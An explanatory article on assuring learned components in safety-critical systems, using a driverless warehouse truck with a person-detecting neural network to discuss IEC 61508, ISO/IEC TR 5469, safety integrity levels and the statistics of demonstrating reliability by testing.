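# Standards for assuring AI in safety-critical systems

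## What does it mean to assure AI in a safety-critical system?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include railway signalling, the flight controls of an airliner, a radiotherapy machine and the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence, backed by evidence, that such a system is safe enough for its use. Engineers have long relied on published standards for this work, most of which were developed for software that people design from a written specification. Manufacturers now also want to use learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Assuring AI in a safety-critical system means producing the same justified confidence when the system includes a learned component.

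The running example is a driverless truck that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. A camera films the floor ahead, a neural network detects people in the images, and the truck must brake to a standstill whenever the network finds a person in its path. Such trucks already have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023), a notice from a maker of safety equipment, lists the detection of persons and the braking system among the functions for which the standard sets a required reliability. The testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) also singles out personnel detection as necessary for safe control of the vehicle. The neural network is the unusual part of the example, because such trucks normally use a laser scanner, which reacts to anything that comes too close, whether a pallet or a person.

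### Hazards, risks and safety functions

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats the main definitions. Harm is physical injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the moving truck. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A safe truck may therefore still carry some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable.

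Management standards use "risk" in a second sense, to mean the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A company can manage this kind of risk well without estimating how often its truck will hit someone.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment and its control systems working correctly. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction to IEC 61508, gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A thermal sensor that cuts the power in time is functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, although it protects against the same hazard. In the warehouse, the camera-triggered stop is functional safety. A low top speed or a separate walkway makes people safer whether or not the electronics work, and good practice puts such measures first.

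That stop is also a safety function, meaning a function that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. It includes every part the stop needs, from the camera, network and wiring to the controller and brakes, so worn brakes make it a bad safety function even if the network is perfect.

### Random and systematic failures

Random failures occur when hardware wears out and breaks, and nobody can predict when any one of them will happen. Engineers handle them by estimating failure rates, adding self-tests and fitting spares. Systematic failures result from the design, specification or process. They recur whenever their cause recurs, and only a change to the design or process removes them.

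A backup unit protects against a broken chip but not against a mistake that both units share. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, describes how the Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance unit shut down when it tried to convert a 64-bit number that was too large to fit into a 16-bit integer. The backup unit had identical hardware and software and had shut down 72 milliseconds earlier for the same reason. The software came from Ariane 4, a rocket with different requirements.

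Carrone points out that software does not wear out, so all of its faults are systematic. Faults in what a neural network has learned are systematic too. If the training pictures contained nobody crouching behind a pallet, the network may miss crouching people in every truck that runs it, and a second camera feeding the same network will not help much.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety function is defined by what it must do and how reliably it must do it. IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Hazard analysis determines what the function must do. It might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm and must stop the blade within one second. Risk assessment determines how reliably the function must work, which depends on whether a failure would bruise the operator's hand or amputate it, and on whether the operator lifts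 the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

IEC 61508 expresses the answer to the second question as a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The truck fails dangerously if it does not stop when a person is in its path. Stopping for a shadow is a nuisance but not a dangerous failure.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous use) | Hourly limit as time between failures | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (low demand) |
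|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The time column assumes non-stop running at the upper limit of each band. Which of the two failure columns applies depends on how often the function has to act. HSE, the workplace-safety regulator for Great Britain, classes a function as low-demand if it has at most one demand a year, and as high-demand or continuous if it has more. An emergency shutdown valve may go years before its first real demand. The truck meets people every day, so the hourly column applies to it.

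For low-demand functions the calculation is short. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces an IEC explanation, gives it as:

hazard rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand

Suppose a plant needs its shutdown valve once in ten years, and its owner can tolerate an uncontrolled release once in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail on at most one demand in 500, which is SIL 2. This calculation holds only if the protection is adequately independent of whatever creates the demand. That condition is easy to break in the warehouse. If one camera both steers the truck and triggers the stop, a dirty lens can send the truck towards a person and also prevent the stop system from detecting them.

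In high-demand mode the hazard rate equals the rate of dangerous failures per hour, so the remaining task is to decide what rate is tolerable. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), a paper on testing image classifiers, cites UK figures for workers in large industrial plants: a maximum tolerable risk of death of 10⁻³ a year and a target of 10⁻⁶. If the target for this one hazard is 10⁻⁵ a year, an invented figure between the two, and a worker spends 1,000 hours a year near the truck, the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. If one failure to stop in fifty kills the worker, because the truck is slow and people usually step aside, the function may fail dangerously up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which corresponds to SIL 2. If one failure in five kills, the requirement rises to SIL 3. The result is only as reliable as these assumptions, and a tenfold change in any of them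 shifts it by one level.

Many companies do not calculate the required level. HSE also describes a qualitative method, in which assessors judge how likely and how serious the hazard is, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avoid it, then use those judgements to determine the level.

A camera system adds one more step, because engineers measure its errors per image or per prediction and the SIL table counts in hours. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) makes the conversion for a robot that works beside a person. Its software repeatedly predicts the region the person's body could occupy and checks whether the robot could touch it. The formula is:

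dangerous failures per hour = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

N is the number of checks in an hour, P(F) is the probability that a prediction fails (some part of the body lies outside the predicted region), and P(D | F) is the probability that a failed prediction ends in contact. The researchers took P(F) from test data. They estimated P(D | F) by replaying each failed prediction at random positions around a simulated robot, at random moments in its movement, to see how often the person and the robot collided.

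In a made-up example, the truck runs ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one failed check in a thousand leads to a collision. The limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would then allow about one failed check in 72 million. The replay step is the method's weak point, because the result depends on where the simulation places people, and real workers may stand somewhere else.

The SIL set by a risk assessment also determines how rigorous development must be, which matters more for software than the failure rate does. Tables in the standard match techniques and management processes to each level. Carrone explains that nobody can directly measure the probability of a systematic failure in software, so developers show that they worked in a way suited to the level. But a SIL is also a target for the rate of dangerous failure, and he notes that if nobody can derive that rate for software with confidence,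 there may be no proof that the software meets it. This gap between careful work and a demonstrated failure rate existed before neural networks were used in trucks.

### Demonstrating safety

The developer of a safety-critical system usually has to convince somebody else that it is safe. In the UK, the enforcing authorities expect a demonstration of safety, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a professional body for engineers. For established technology, developers normally show that they followed standards and recognised codes of practice. Where none exist, they can argue from first principles, and the IET recommends a precautionary approach if the consequences could be severe and there is real uncertainty. The IET also says that AI has no generally agreed norms of good safety practice yet.

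Such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For the truck, the setting might be one warehouse with known lighting and a fixed speed limit, and the argument may no longer hold if the lighting changes. The evidence might include braking tests, detection results and records of how the developers chose the training pictures.

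### Who writes the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. SC 42, their joint subcommittee on AI, wrote ISO/IEC TR 5469. SC 65A is the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) reports that SC 42 drafted TR 5469 in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508.

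The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write AI standards through a committee called JTC 21, including those intended to support the EU's AI Act. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, takes part in international drafting and publishes the results in Britain, often unchanged. For example, BSI's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023) is identical to ISO 3691-4. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, a government cybersecurity agency, is also abbreviated BSI, so it is called the German Federal Office below.

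### Which documents contain requirements

An ISO publication on AI safety can be one of several types of document. The joint rulebook of ISO/IEC (2026) sets out what each type may contain and how many votes it needs. Participating members are the national bodies that take an active part in a committee.

| Document | May it contain requirements? | Votes needed to publish |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
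| Technical specification | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members' votes |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | Yes | Simple majority |
| Technical report | No | Simple majority |

A committee can choose a technical specification when the subject is still developing or when members cannot agree on an International Standard. It can publish a publicly available specification (PAS) to meet an urgent market need, but must convert it into another type of document or let it lapse within six years. A technical report may contain only information, not requirements or even recommendations, so a supplier cannot conform to one, even if it advertises "compliance".

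None of these documents is binding by itself. IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use. A standard gains legal force when a law or regulation makes it compulsory, or when two companies write it into a contract. The EU mostly uses harmonised standards, which manufacturers can choose whether to follow. These are European standards that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, and a manufacturer who doesn't has to show that it meets them another way. Even an entirely voluntary standard can matter in practice, because regulators tend to look to standards first for examples of good practice.

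### What counts as a mature standard

A mature standard has requirements that can be checked, agreed methods for meeting them, a record of use, and assessors competent to judge conformity. "The truck shall detect people reliably" is not a checkable requirement, because two honest assessors could disagree about whether a given truck meets it. "The truck shall stop before touching a test figure of this size, at every speed up to its maximum" can be checked. Developers need agreed methods so that they know in advance what evidence will be enough. A record of use means that products have gone into service under the standard and that experience with them has informed the standard. Without competent assessors, a certificate is not good evidence that a product conforms.

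IEC 61508 passes this test for conventional equipment. Its first parts date from 1998 and its second edition from 2010 (IEC, 2010), and test bodies routinely certify components against its levels. However, the Bureau of Indian Standards text states that mature functional-safety standards do not currently cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. The truck's manufacturer can take the brakes, wiring and controller to an assessor who has judged hundreds like them, but has no mature standard for assessing the network.

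## Why do established safety standards not fit machine learning?

IEC 61508-3 sets out how to keep systematic faults out of software. Engineers specify what the software must do, then design, code and verify it, linking each step to the one before. A neural network disrupts almost every step, although most of the equipment around it still fits the standard.

### How IEC 61508-3 controls faults in software

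The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for developers and assessors, turns the standard into checklists. The software requirements must be clear, unambiguous and testable, and they must cover every mode of operation. The design method must support modularity so that engineers can check the parts separately. Each requirement has its own label, and at any later stage engineers should be able to trace any piece of code or test back to a requirement.

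According to the University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024), forward tracing checks that later stages address every requirement, while backward tracing checks that every implementation decision is justified by a requirement. Code that no requirement justifies adds complexity and may not improve safety.

The warehouse truck's brake controller suits this process well. It might be required to apply the brakes within 100 milliseconds of a stop signal. One module does this, and engineers can read its code and time its response on a test bench.

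A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique has to justify the omission. The main changes from one SIL to the next are:

| SIL | Writing the requirements | Minimum rigour of the evidence | Who assesses the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Structured ordinary language may be enough | Judgement, with few or no objective pass criteria | An independent person |
| 2 | As for SIL 1 | As for SIL 1 | An independent person or department |
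| 3 | Semi-formal methods (such as state diagrams) and two-way tracing highly recommended | Objective criteria, such as coverage figures, where available | An independent department or organisation |
| 4 | Formal (mathematical) methods also highly recommended | The highest available, such as formal proof | An independent organisation |

Where the last column gives two options, new technology is one reason to choose the more independent assessor. At SIL 2, a truck with a neural network would therefore probably need assessors from a separate department.

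### Where a learned component breaks the process

Clause 9.2 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, lists five problems with verifying AI. AI has no specification written in advance, its behaviours are hard to separate, tests cover too little, its outputs are hard to predict, and conditions drift after installation.

The first problem is the lack of a conventional specification. Nobody can write down in pixels what a person looks like, so developers collect pictures, label the people in them and train the network on the result. The training data and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, then take the place of a specification. TR 5469 gives the example of a system that must detect all pedestrians, and raises the question of whether that includes a person in a wheelchair. In a conventional project, a numbered requirement would answer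 the question and a test would refer to it, but in the truck's project the answer may depend on whether the training pictures happened to include wheelchairs.

Developers can reduce this problem by giving the network a narrower task. TR 5469 describes a warehouse robot much like the truck, except that its network estimates the distance at each point in the camera image instead of recognising people. Other software turns those distances into a 3D view, and the robot stops if a check of that view finds a safety violation. Engineers can measure distance, so they can define a correct output. Standards for safety sensors, such as IEC 61496, also define detection in measurable terms. The developers still have to decide how many training images are enough, and whether the customer's warehouse resembles the one in the images.

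Engineers normally design for safety by matching each hazard to one or more measures and preventing the measures from interfering with each other, so that they can verify each one alone. With a neural network, a measure is often just more training pictures. Suppose the truck misses people in dark clothing, and its developers add 5,000 pictures of them. Retraining changes the same weights (the numbers that determine the network's output) that help it detect everybody else. The new network may do better on dark clothing and worse on people half hidden by shelves, so the developers have to test everything again. Choosing the network design carefully does not prevent this because, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out, the design determines how a model learns but not what it will learn.

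The standard's coding rules, such as limits on pointers and interrupts, cause less trouble because they work for the libraries that run the network. But an inspector could find no fault in any line of those libraries and still not know whether the truck stops for someone in a wheelchair, because that depends on the network's weights, which are learned in training rather than written by a programmer.

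Structural coverage is less useful for testing neural networks because the structure of a network's code reflects little of the problem it solves. This technique, included in IEC 61508-3, measures how many of a program's statements or branches the tests have executed. If conventional software has a separate branch for a loaded truck, a test that executes this branch also tests how the software handles a loaded truck. A typical network has hardly any branches, so one picture of an empty aisle can execute every line of its code, giving 100% statement coverage before anyone has tested the network on a picture of a person.

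The outputs are also hard to predict. A fixed network will normally give the same output for the same image, but two images that look alike to a person can produce very different outputs. TR 5469 cites research in which stickers on objects made a model's output badly wrong, and warns that ordinary noise in the input could also shift the output. A tester who sees the truck stop for a worker under one lamp cannot assume that it will stop for the same worker under another.

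IEC 61508-3 calls for an impact analysis and new tests when somebody modifies the software, but drift in operating conditions can make a network unsafe without any modification. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that determines the smallest acceptable distance between a worker and a machine. If the machine later runs faster, the model will accept distances that are now too short. A hand-written limit would also be wrong, but an engineer could trace the requirement to one line of code and correct the number. The network would need new data, retraining and another full round of tests.

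### Which techniques carry over

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the tables of techniques in IEC 61508-3 and comments on how each applies to AI. The main results are:

| Techniques in IEC 61508-3 | Comment in TR 5469 |
|---|---|
| Black-box, performance, stress and interface tests; simulation | Applicable |
| Probabilistic testing | Applicable, given a target probability and a systematically specified test set |
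| Impact analysis, configuration management, regression tests | Applicable; developers should plan in advance for events that trigger a change to the model |
| Fault trees and event trees | Applicable; the analysis should also cover the data |
| Tracing system safety requirements to software safety requirements | Applicable to general-purpose software; sometimes difficult for the model |
| Coding standards, language subsets, strongly typed languages | Applicable to the libraries; very difficult for the model |
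| Structural coverage | Applicable to code, including code that describes the model; covering the possible inputs is difficult |
| Formal proof | Possible for portions of the code, hardly for a whole AI application |
| Stateless design (software that keeps no memory between steps) | Not appropriate |
| AI for fault correction; dynamic reconfiguration | Under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3 |

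The annex is more encouraging than it should be. Most of its comments say that a technique is applicable to AI "as well", without explaining how. For example, it says this about tracing software requirements to the software architecture, although clause 9.2 says that machine learning leaves no individual specification statements to trace. Much of the mismatch arises because the annex, according to a note at its start, covers only elements that already comply with current functional-safety standards. In the truck, these are mainly the software around the network.

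Earlier reviews also found that existing standards partly fit machine learning. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) concluded that the main verification activities in IEC 61508-3 remain valid for neural networks but that most of them need new techniques. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) examined the software techniques in the road-vehicle standard derived from IEC 61508. Many still applied directly, but the highly recommended techniques that did were mostly for the lower integrity levels. The standard therefore fit worst at the higher levels, which cover the most dangerous failures.

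### Does IEC 61508 forbid AI?

TR 5469 states in clause 6.1 that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The clause does not name any standard that forbids AI, and it names only ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, as including material on AI.

Some engineers believe that IEC 61508 comes close to banning AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, says the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and takes no position at SIL 1. This is broader than the entry the post relies on, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in Table A.2 of Part 3. *AI at work* (2021) and *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) both interpret the entry as covering AI that corrects errors. The 2020 paper says the standard advises against such AI because of its dynamic reconfiguration,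 meaning that the system changes itself while running. The truck's network detects people and its weights stay fixed in use, so the entry does not describe it.

Even where the entry applies, a developer may still use a "not recommended" technique if they justify the choice. The series is also inconsistent about AI. *AI at work* notes that Part 7 calls AI a very efficient way to predict and control faults.

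The current tables therefore neither permit nor forbid the truck's network. They date from 2010, and voting on Part 7 of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC. Until new tables replace them, an assessor can look up the recommended techniques for the brake controller at SIL 2 but has no such list for the network. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that choosing measures by SIL can hardly be carried over to machine learning, and that developers should instead justify their measures case by case.

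### Requirements that keep changing

*Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) examines how companies handle requirements in practice. Between March and June 2025, Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on AI that lets vehicles sense their surroundings, mostly in the Swedish automotive industry. The paper gives 13 as the number of companies, but its list of interviewees names only 11, because Volvo and Zenseact each appear twice. Saeeda and Abraham coded more than 800 transcript passages and grouped them into five themes.

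The main finding from the interviews is that companies build up "requirements debt", which is requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous or out of date and cause more work later. For example, a team retrains a model and the system behaves differently, but the requirements still describe the old behaviour. Testers then fall behind because software updates arrive faster than they can verify them. New sensors cause similar trouble if the team postpones recalibrating the software that combines their data. One interviewee said that risk analyses give different scores as tools and methods change, which forces the team to adapt its tests. Under IEC 61508-3, developers are supposed to set the requirements first and derive the behaviour from them, but the interviews describe behaviour changing before the requirements do.

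The study does not show how common the problem is or whether it has made any vehicle unsafe. It also has no comparison group of teams that write conventional software. Some of the causes have little to do with machine learning and would change the requirements for hand-written software too. These include differences in national test rules, improvements in sensors, and some customers now wanting to watch Netflix in the car.

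### How much of the difficulty comes from AI?

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper on automated driving, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that current research, standards and regulation separate "AI-related" problems too strictly from other problems. They come from TU Braunschweig and from companies including Mercedes-Benz and Infineon. They start from the fact that developers cannot foresee everything a vehicle will meet on the road, whether its software is learned or hand-written. In both cases, developers have to define safe behaviour, describe the conditions of use and monitor the vehicles after release. The engineer Philip Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-shaped model of development that safety standards use. Nolte and colleagues reply that open environments also break this model.

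Some problems are specific to AI. Developers have to show that a dataset has suitable labels and covers the possible inputs. Engineers cannot follow the inner workings of a large network, and a slight change in its input can change its output significantly.

Two variations on the truck example test their argument. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the camera and network with an ordinary laser scanner. The scanner only has to report any object within a set distance, so nobody needs to define what a person looks like. The specification problem disappears, although the warehouse is just as open an environment. If the manufacturer instead keeps the camera but asks programmers to write the person detector by hand, they still have no adequate specification. The problem therefore comes mainly from the task of recognising people. This supports the claim that learning is not the root of the problem,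 but it also suggests that the task can matter more than the environment.

Some problems remain even when the specification is complete. Suppose a network calculates the truck's braking distance from speed, load and slope, for which physics gives the right answer. Engineers still could not trace a weight to a requirement or correct one output without risking others, and they would still learn very little from branch coverage. But because the network has only three inputs, they could compare it with the formula at millions of points. TR 5469 similarly says that developers can demonstrate compatibility with functional-safety requirements where a known scientific relationship leads to a transparent and sufficiently complete model, and that this is hard where no such model exists.

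Nolte and colleagues' argument therefore explains two of the five problems fairly well, because the missing specification comes mostly from the task and drift comes mostly from the surroundings. It explains much less about inseparable behaviours, uninformative code coverage and unpredictable outputs, which come from how a network learns and stores what it has learned. The truck's manufacturer can make the specification easier by having the network estimate distances, and can limit drift by controlling the lighting and the truck's speed, but neither step would let an assessor inspect the network as they inspect the brake controller.

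## How much testing would show that a learned component is safe enough?

An assessor who cannot inspect the truck's network can still run the truck among people and count how often it fails to stop when it should. Simple statistics give the length of test needed to support a given claim, and for most safety functions that test is very long.

### How many failure-free hours?

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Testers usually want a test that a system with a failure rate of λ or worse would pass no more than 5% of the time, which they call 95% confidence that the rate is below λ. This gives:

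e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

For a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the truck must run for 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure. The table gives the same calculation for the upper limit of each SIL and for the truck's invented target of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

| Limit to demonstrate (per hour) | Failure-free hours | One truck, non-stop | 1,000 trucks, non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
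| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ (the truck) | 6 million | 680 years | 8 months |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

A fleet of 1,000 trucks makes some of these tests feasible, but it would also put people near trucks that have not been shown to be safe. A single failure raises the amount of testing required from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ.

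For functions that act on demand, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure per demand. Showing that p is below 1 in 100 takes 299 failure-free demands, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The shutdown valve that is allowed to fail once in 500 demands needs about 1,500 failure-free trials, which is feasible on a test bench.

IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing most strongly at SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, where it is hardest to do. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that Part 3 highly recommends it for validation at that level, while Part 7 recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

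### Where the assumptions fail in a warehouse

The calculation assumes independent trials. At ten checks a second, the truck's network processes 3,000 images in five minutes, but if it faces one worker the whole time, the images are nearly identical and cannot show that its miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that failures cluster because inputs that make software fail are often close together, and a system that enters such a region tends to stay there. For example, the network may keep missing a worker behind a pallet for as long as the worker crouches. Encounters with people are therefore a better unit to count than images, although even encounters are alike if the same twenty employees walk past in the same jackets. Salako and Zhao also found that a test without failures can sometimes justify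 less confidence than a test with some, because the lack of failures may also mean that the trials were too similar.

Test conditions must also match use. Suppose the network misses 1 person in 10,000 in ordinary light and 1 in 50 in low sun at the loading dock. If the dock accounts for 0.1% of test encounters but 5% of encounters at the customer's site, the overall miss rate rises about ninefold, from 1.2 to 11 in 10,000. *CUBICS* (2026) partly addresses this problem by estimating a failure probability for each situation instead of one global rate. Engineers can then recalculate the overall rate for a new warehouse, but they first have to identify the situations and run enough trials in each.

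The third assumption is that the model does not change. Developers who find that the network has missed a person will want to retrain it and restart the count. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite an older result that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Even this may be too optimistic for a network, because retraining can make it worse at detecting other people.

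Finally, somebody has to notice the failures, and a failure produces no accident report if a worker steps aside in time. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain how to use recorded data to judge the decisions of a vehicle's safety monitor afterwards. If the monitor did not intervene, analysts can compare its decision with what happened next. If it did intervene, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually with a simulation that may be wrong.

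### From accuracy per image to missed people

A supplier may correctly report that its network is 99.9% accurate on single images even though the network misses the person in one out of ten images that show one. This would happen if one image in 100 showed a person and the network made no other mistakes, because it would then be wrong on only one image in 1,000.

Safety also depends on when the errors occur. At 36,000 images an hour, an error rate of one in 1,000 means 36 errors an hour. If these are isolated misses, the truck processes another image a tenth of a second later and will probably stop. If they are consecutive, the truck fails to detect a person for 3.6 seconds, in which it travels more than five metres at 1.5 metres a second. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, accuracy helps developers manage training but is not generally enough to ensure safety, and a single metric can hide the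 misclassifications that matter.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the opposite direction, deriving a requirement on the network from a safety objective. The example is an aircraft emergency-braking system that uses a camera and a neural network to detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. Pai considers only the warning to the crew, not the automatic braking. Pilots remain the main protection, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with an allowed probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The share left for missed signs is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

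The network has 12 images in which to find the sign, and the system confirms a sign if it appears in at least six of the network's 12 results. A missed warning therefore takes seven or more misses. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the binomial formula gives:

P(missed warning) = Σ C(12, m) pᵐ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, for m = 7 to 12

The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement for p at 0.1, which gives a result of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A system could thus miss fewer than one sign in 5,000 even if its network misses one image in ten. Pai calculates that developers need at least 26,393 independent images from a representative distribution to keep the error in the measured miss rate within 0.012.

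Pai acknowledges that consecutive video frames are not independent, but says that the formula serves only to set requirements and that engineers must verify the system on real, correlated sequences. This verification is essential because a network can meet the requirement per image and still fail the objective. If mud on a sign makes the network miss all 12 images, for example, the vote does not help. In the extreme case where misses always come twelve at a time, a 10% miss rate per image means that the system misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the objective. Testing the objective directly would take about 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no missed warning. Such a large test is possible mainly because the pilots carry most of the responsibility.

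### The classic limits

The difficulty of showing by testing that a component is safe enough predates the use of neural networks in safety equipment. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

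Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could find and fix bugs until the trend predicted sufficient reliability. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Testing takes far less time for a system that receives inputs rarely but processes them quickly. If software gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The truck's network receives ten images a second, so its testing can't be shortened this way.

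Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief and updates it with evidence. After t hours without failure, an assessor with no useful prior belief can expect only a 50:50 chance of another t hours without failure. To conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours after testing for only a thousand, an assessor must essentially believe it before the test begins.

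Both papers concern conventional software, but the arithmetic does not depend on how the software was produced. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, although later writers often credited them with one. They say the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, so other kinds of evidence may be able to change it.

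### What prior evidence can add

Prior evidence includes the quality of development, earlier test results and experience with similar products. A formula in the 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad shows how much this evidence can reduce testing. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that a classifier's failure probability is far below the limit b. About 0.75/b failure-free decisions then raise confidence that the classifier meets the limit to 95%, even under the most pessimistic beliefs compatible with that starting point. This is a quarter of the usual 3/b. For a limit of 10⁻⁷, it reduces the test from about 30 million decisions to about 7.5 million, which is a useful reduction but still a long test.

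The amount of testing required also depends on how the assessor expresses the prior belief, even when the software is the same. Salako and Muhammad (2025) start with a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely. With this prior, the assessor needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. If the assessor commits to only a few features of the same prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the number can rise about tenfold, to 46,861. One failure during testing increases these totals to 9,229 and 52,320.

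Failures can weaken a cautious argument even more. In the 2026 paper, an assessor who sees one failure and knows whether it was a miss or a false alarm may never regain the required confidence, however long the later test. This happens if the assessor cannot rule out that a good classifier would practically never fail in that way. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred can regain confidence after a finite test. Records that omit the type of failure can therefore lead to dangerously optimistic claims, so the truck's manufacturer should log missed people separately from unnecessary stops.

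In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that good development practice is evidence that software may contain no faults, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. This argument could help with the truck's brake controller, which is small and has a clear specification. It helps much less with the network, because evaluations have repeatedly shown that leading pedestrian detectors still miss people, as Salako and Muhammad note.

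### What simulation and proof can add

Simulation largely removes the shortage of test hours. If 10,000 copies of a simulated warehouse each run at ten times normal speed, they complete 30 million hours in less than two weeks. The simulations can also include dangerous encounters that nobody would stage with real workers. ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests making rare events with severe consequences more frequent in the input data, in proportion to their risk. Testers must then reweight the results to match real frequencies before they calculate a failure rate.

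Simulated testing raises doubt about whether the simulator is accurate. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible, so confidence depended more on whether the test equipment and the means of judging each answer were trustworthy. Suppose a worker carries a large mirror through the real warehouse once every 100,000 hours and the truck always hits that worker, but the simulator has no mirrors. The real failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the SIL 3 limit, and no amount of simulated testing will reveal it. Physical tests can check how well the simulator reproduces known situations, but they are too few to find most of the rare ones it omits.

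Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of sampling. For neural networks, a common aim is to prove robustness to changes in the input. Given an image in which the network detects a person, a program calculates bounds on the outputs the network could give if every pixel changed by up to a set amount. If every output within those bounds still reports a person, no change up to that size can make the network miss the person. No test could try all those variations one by one. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, extending such guarantees to large networks remains a challenge.

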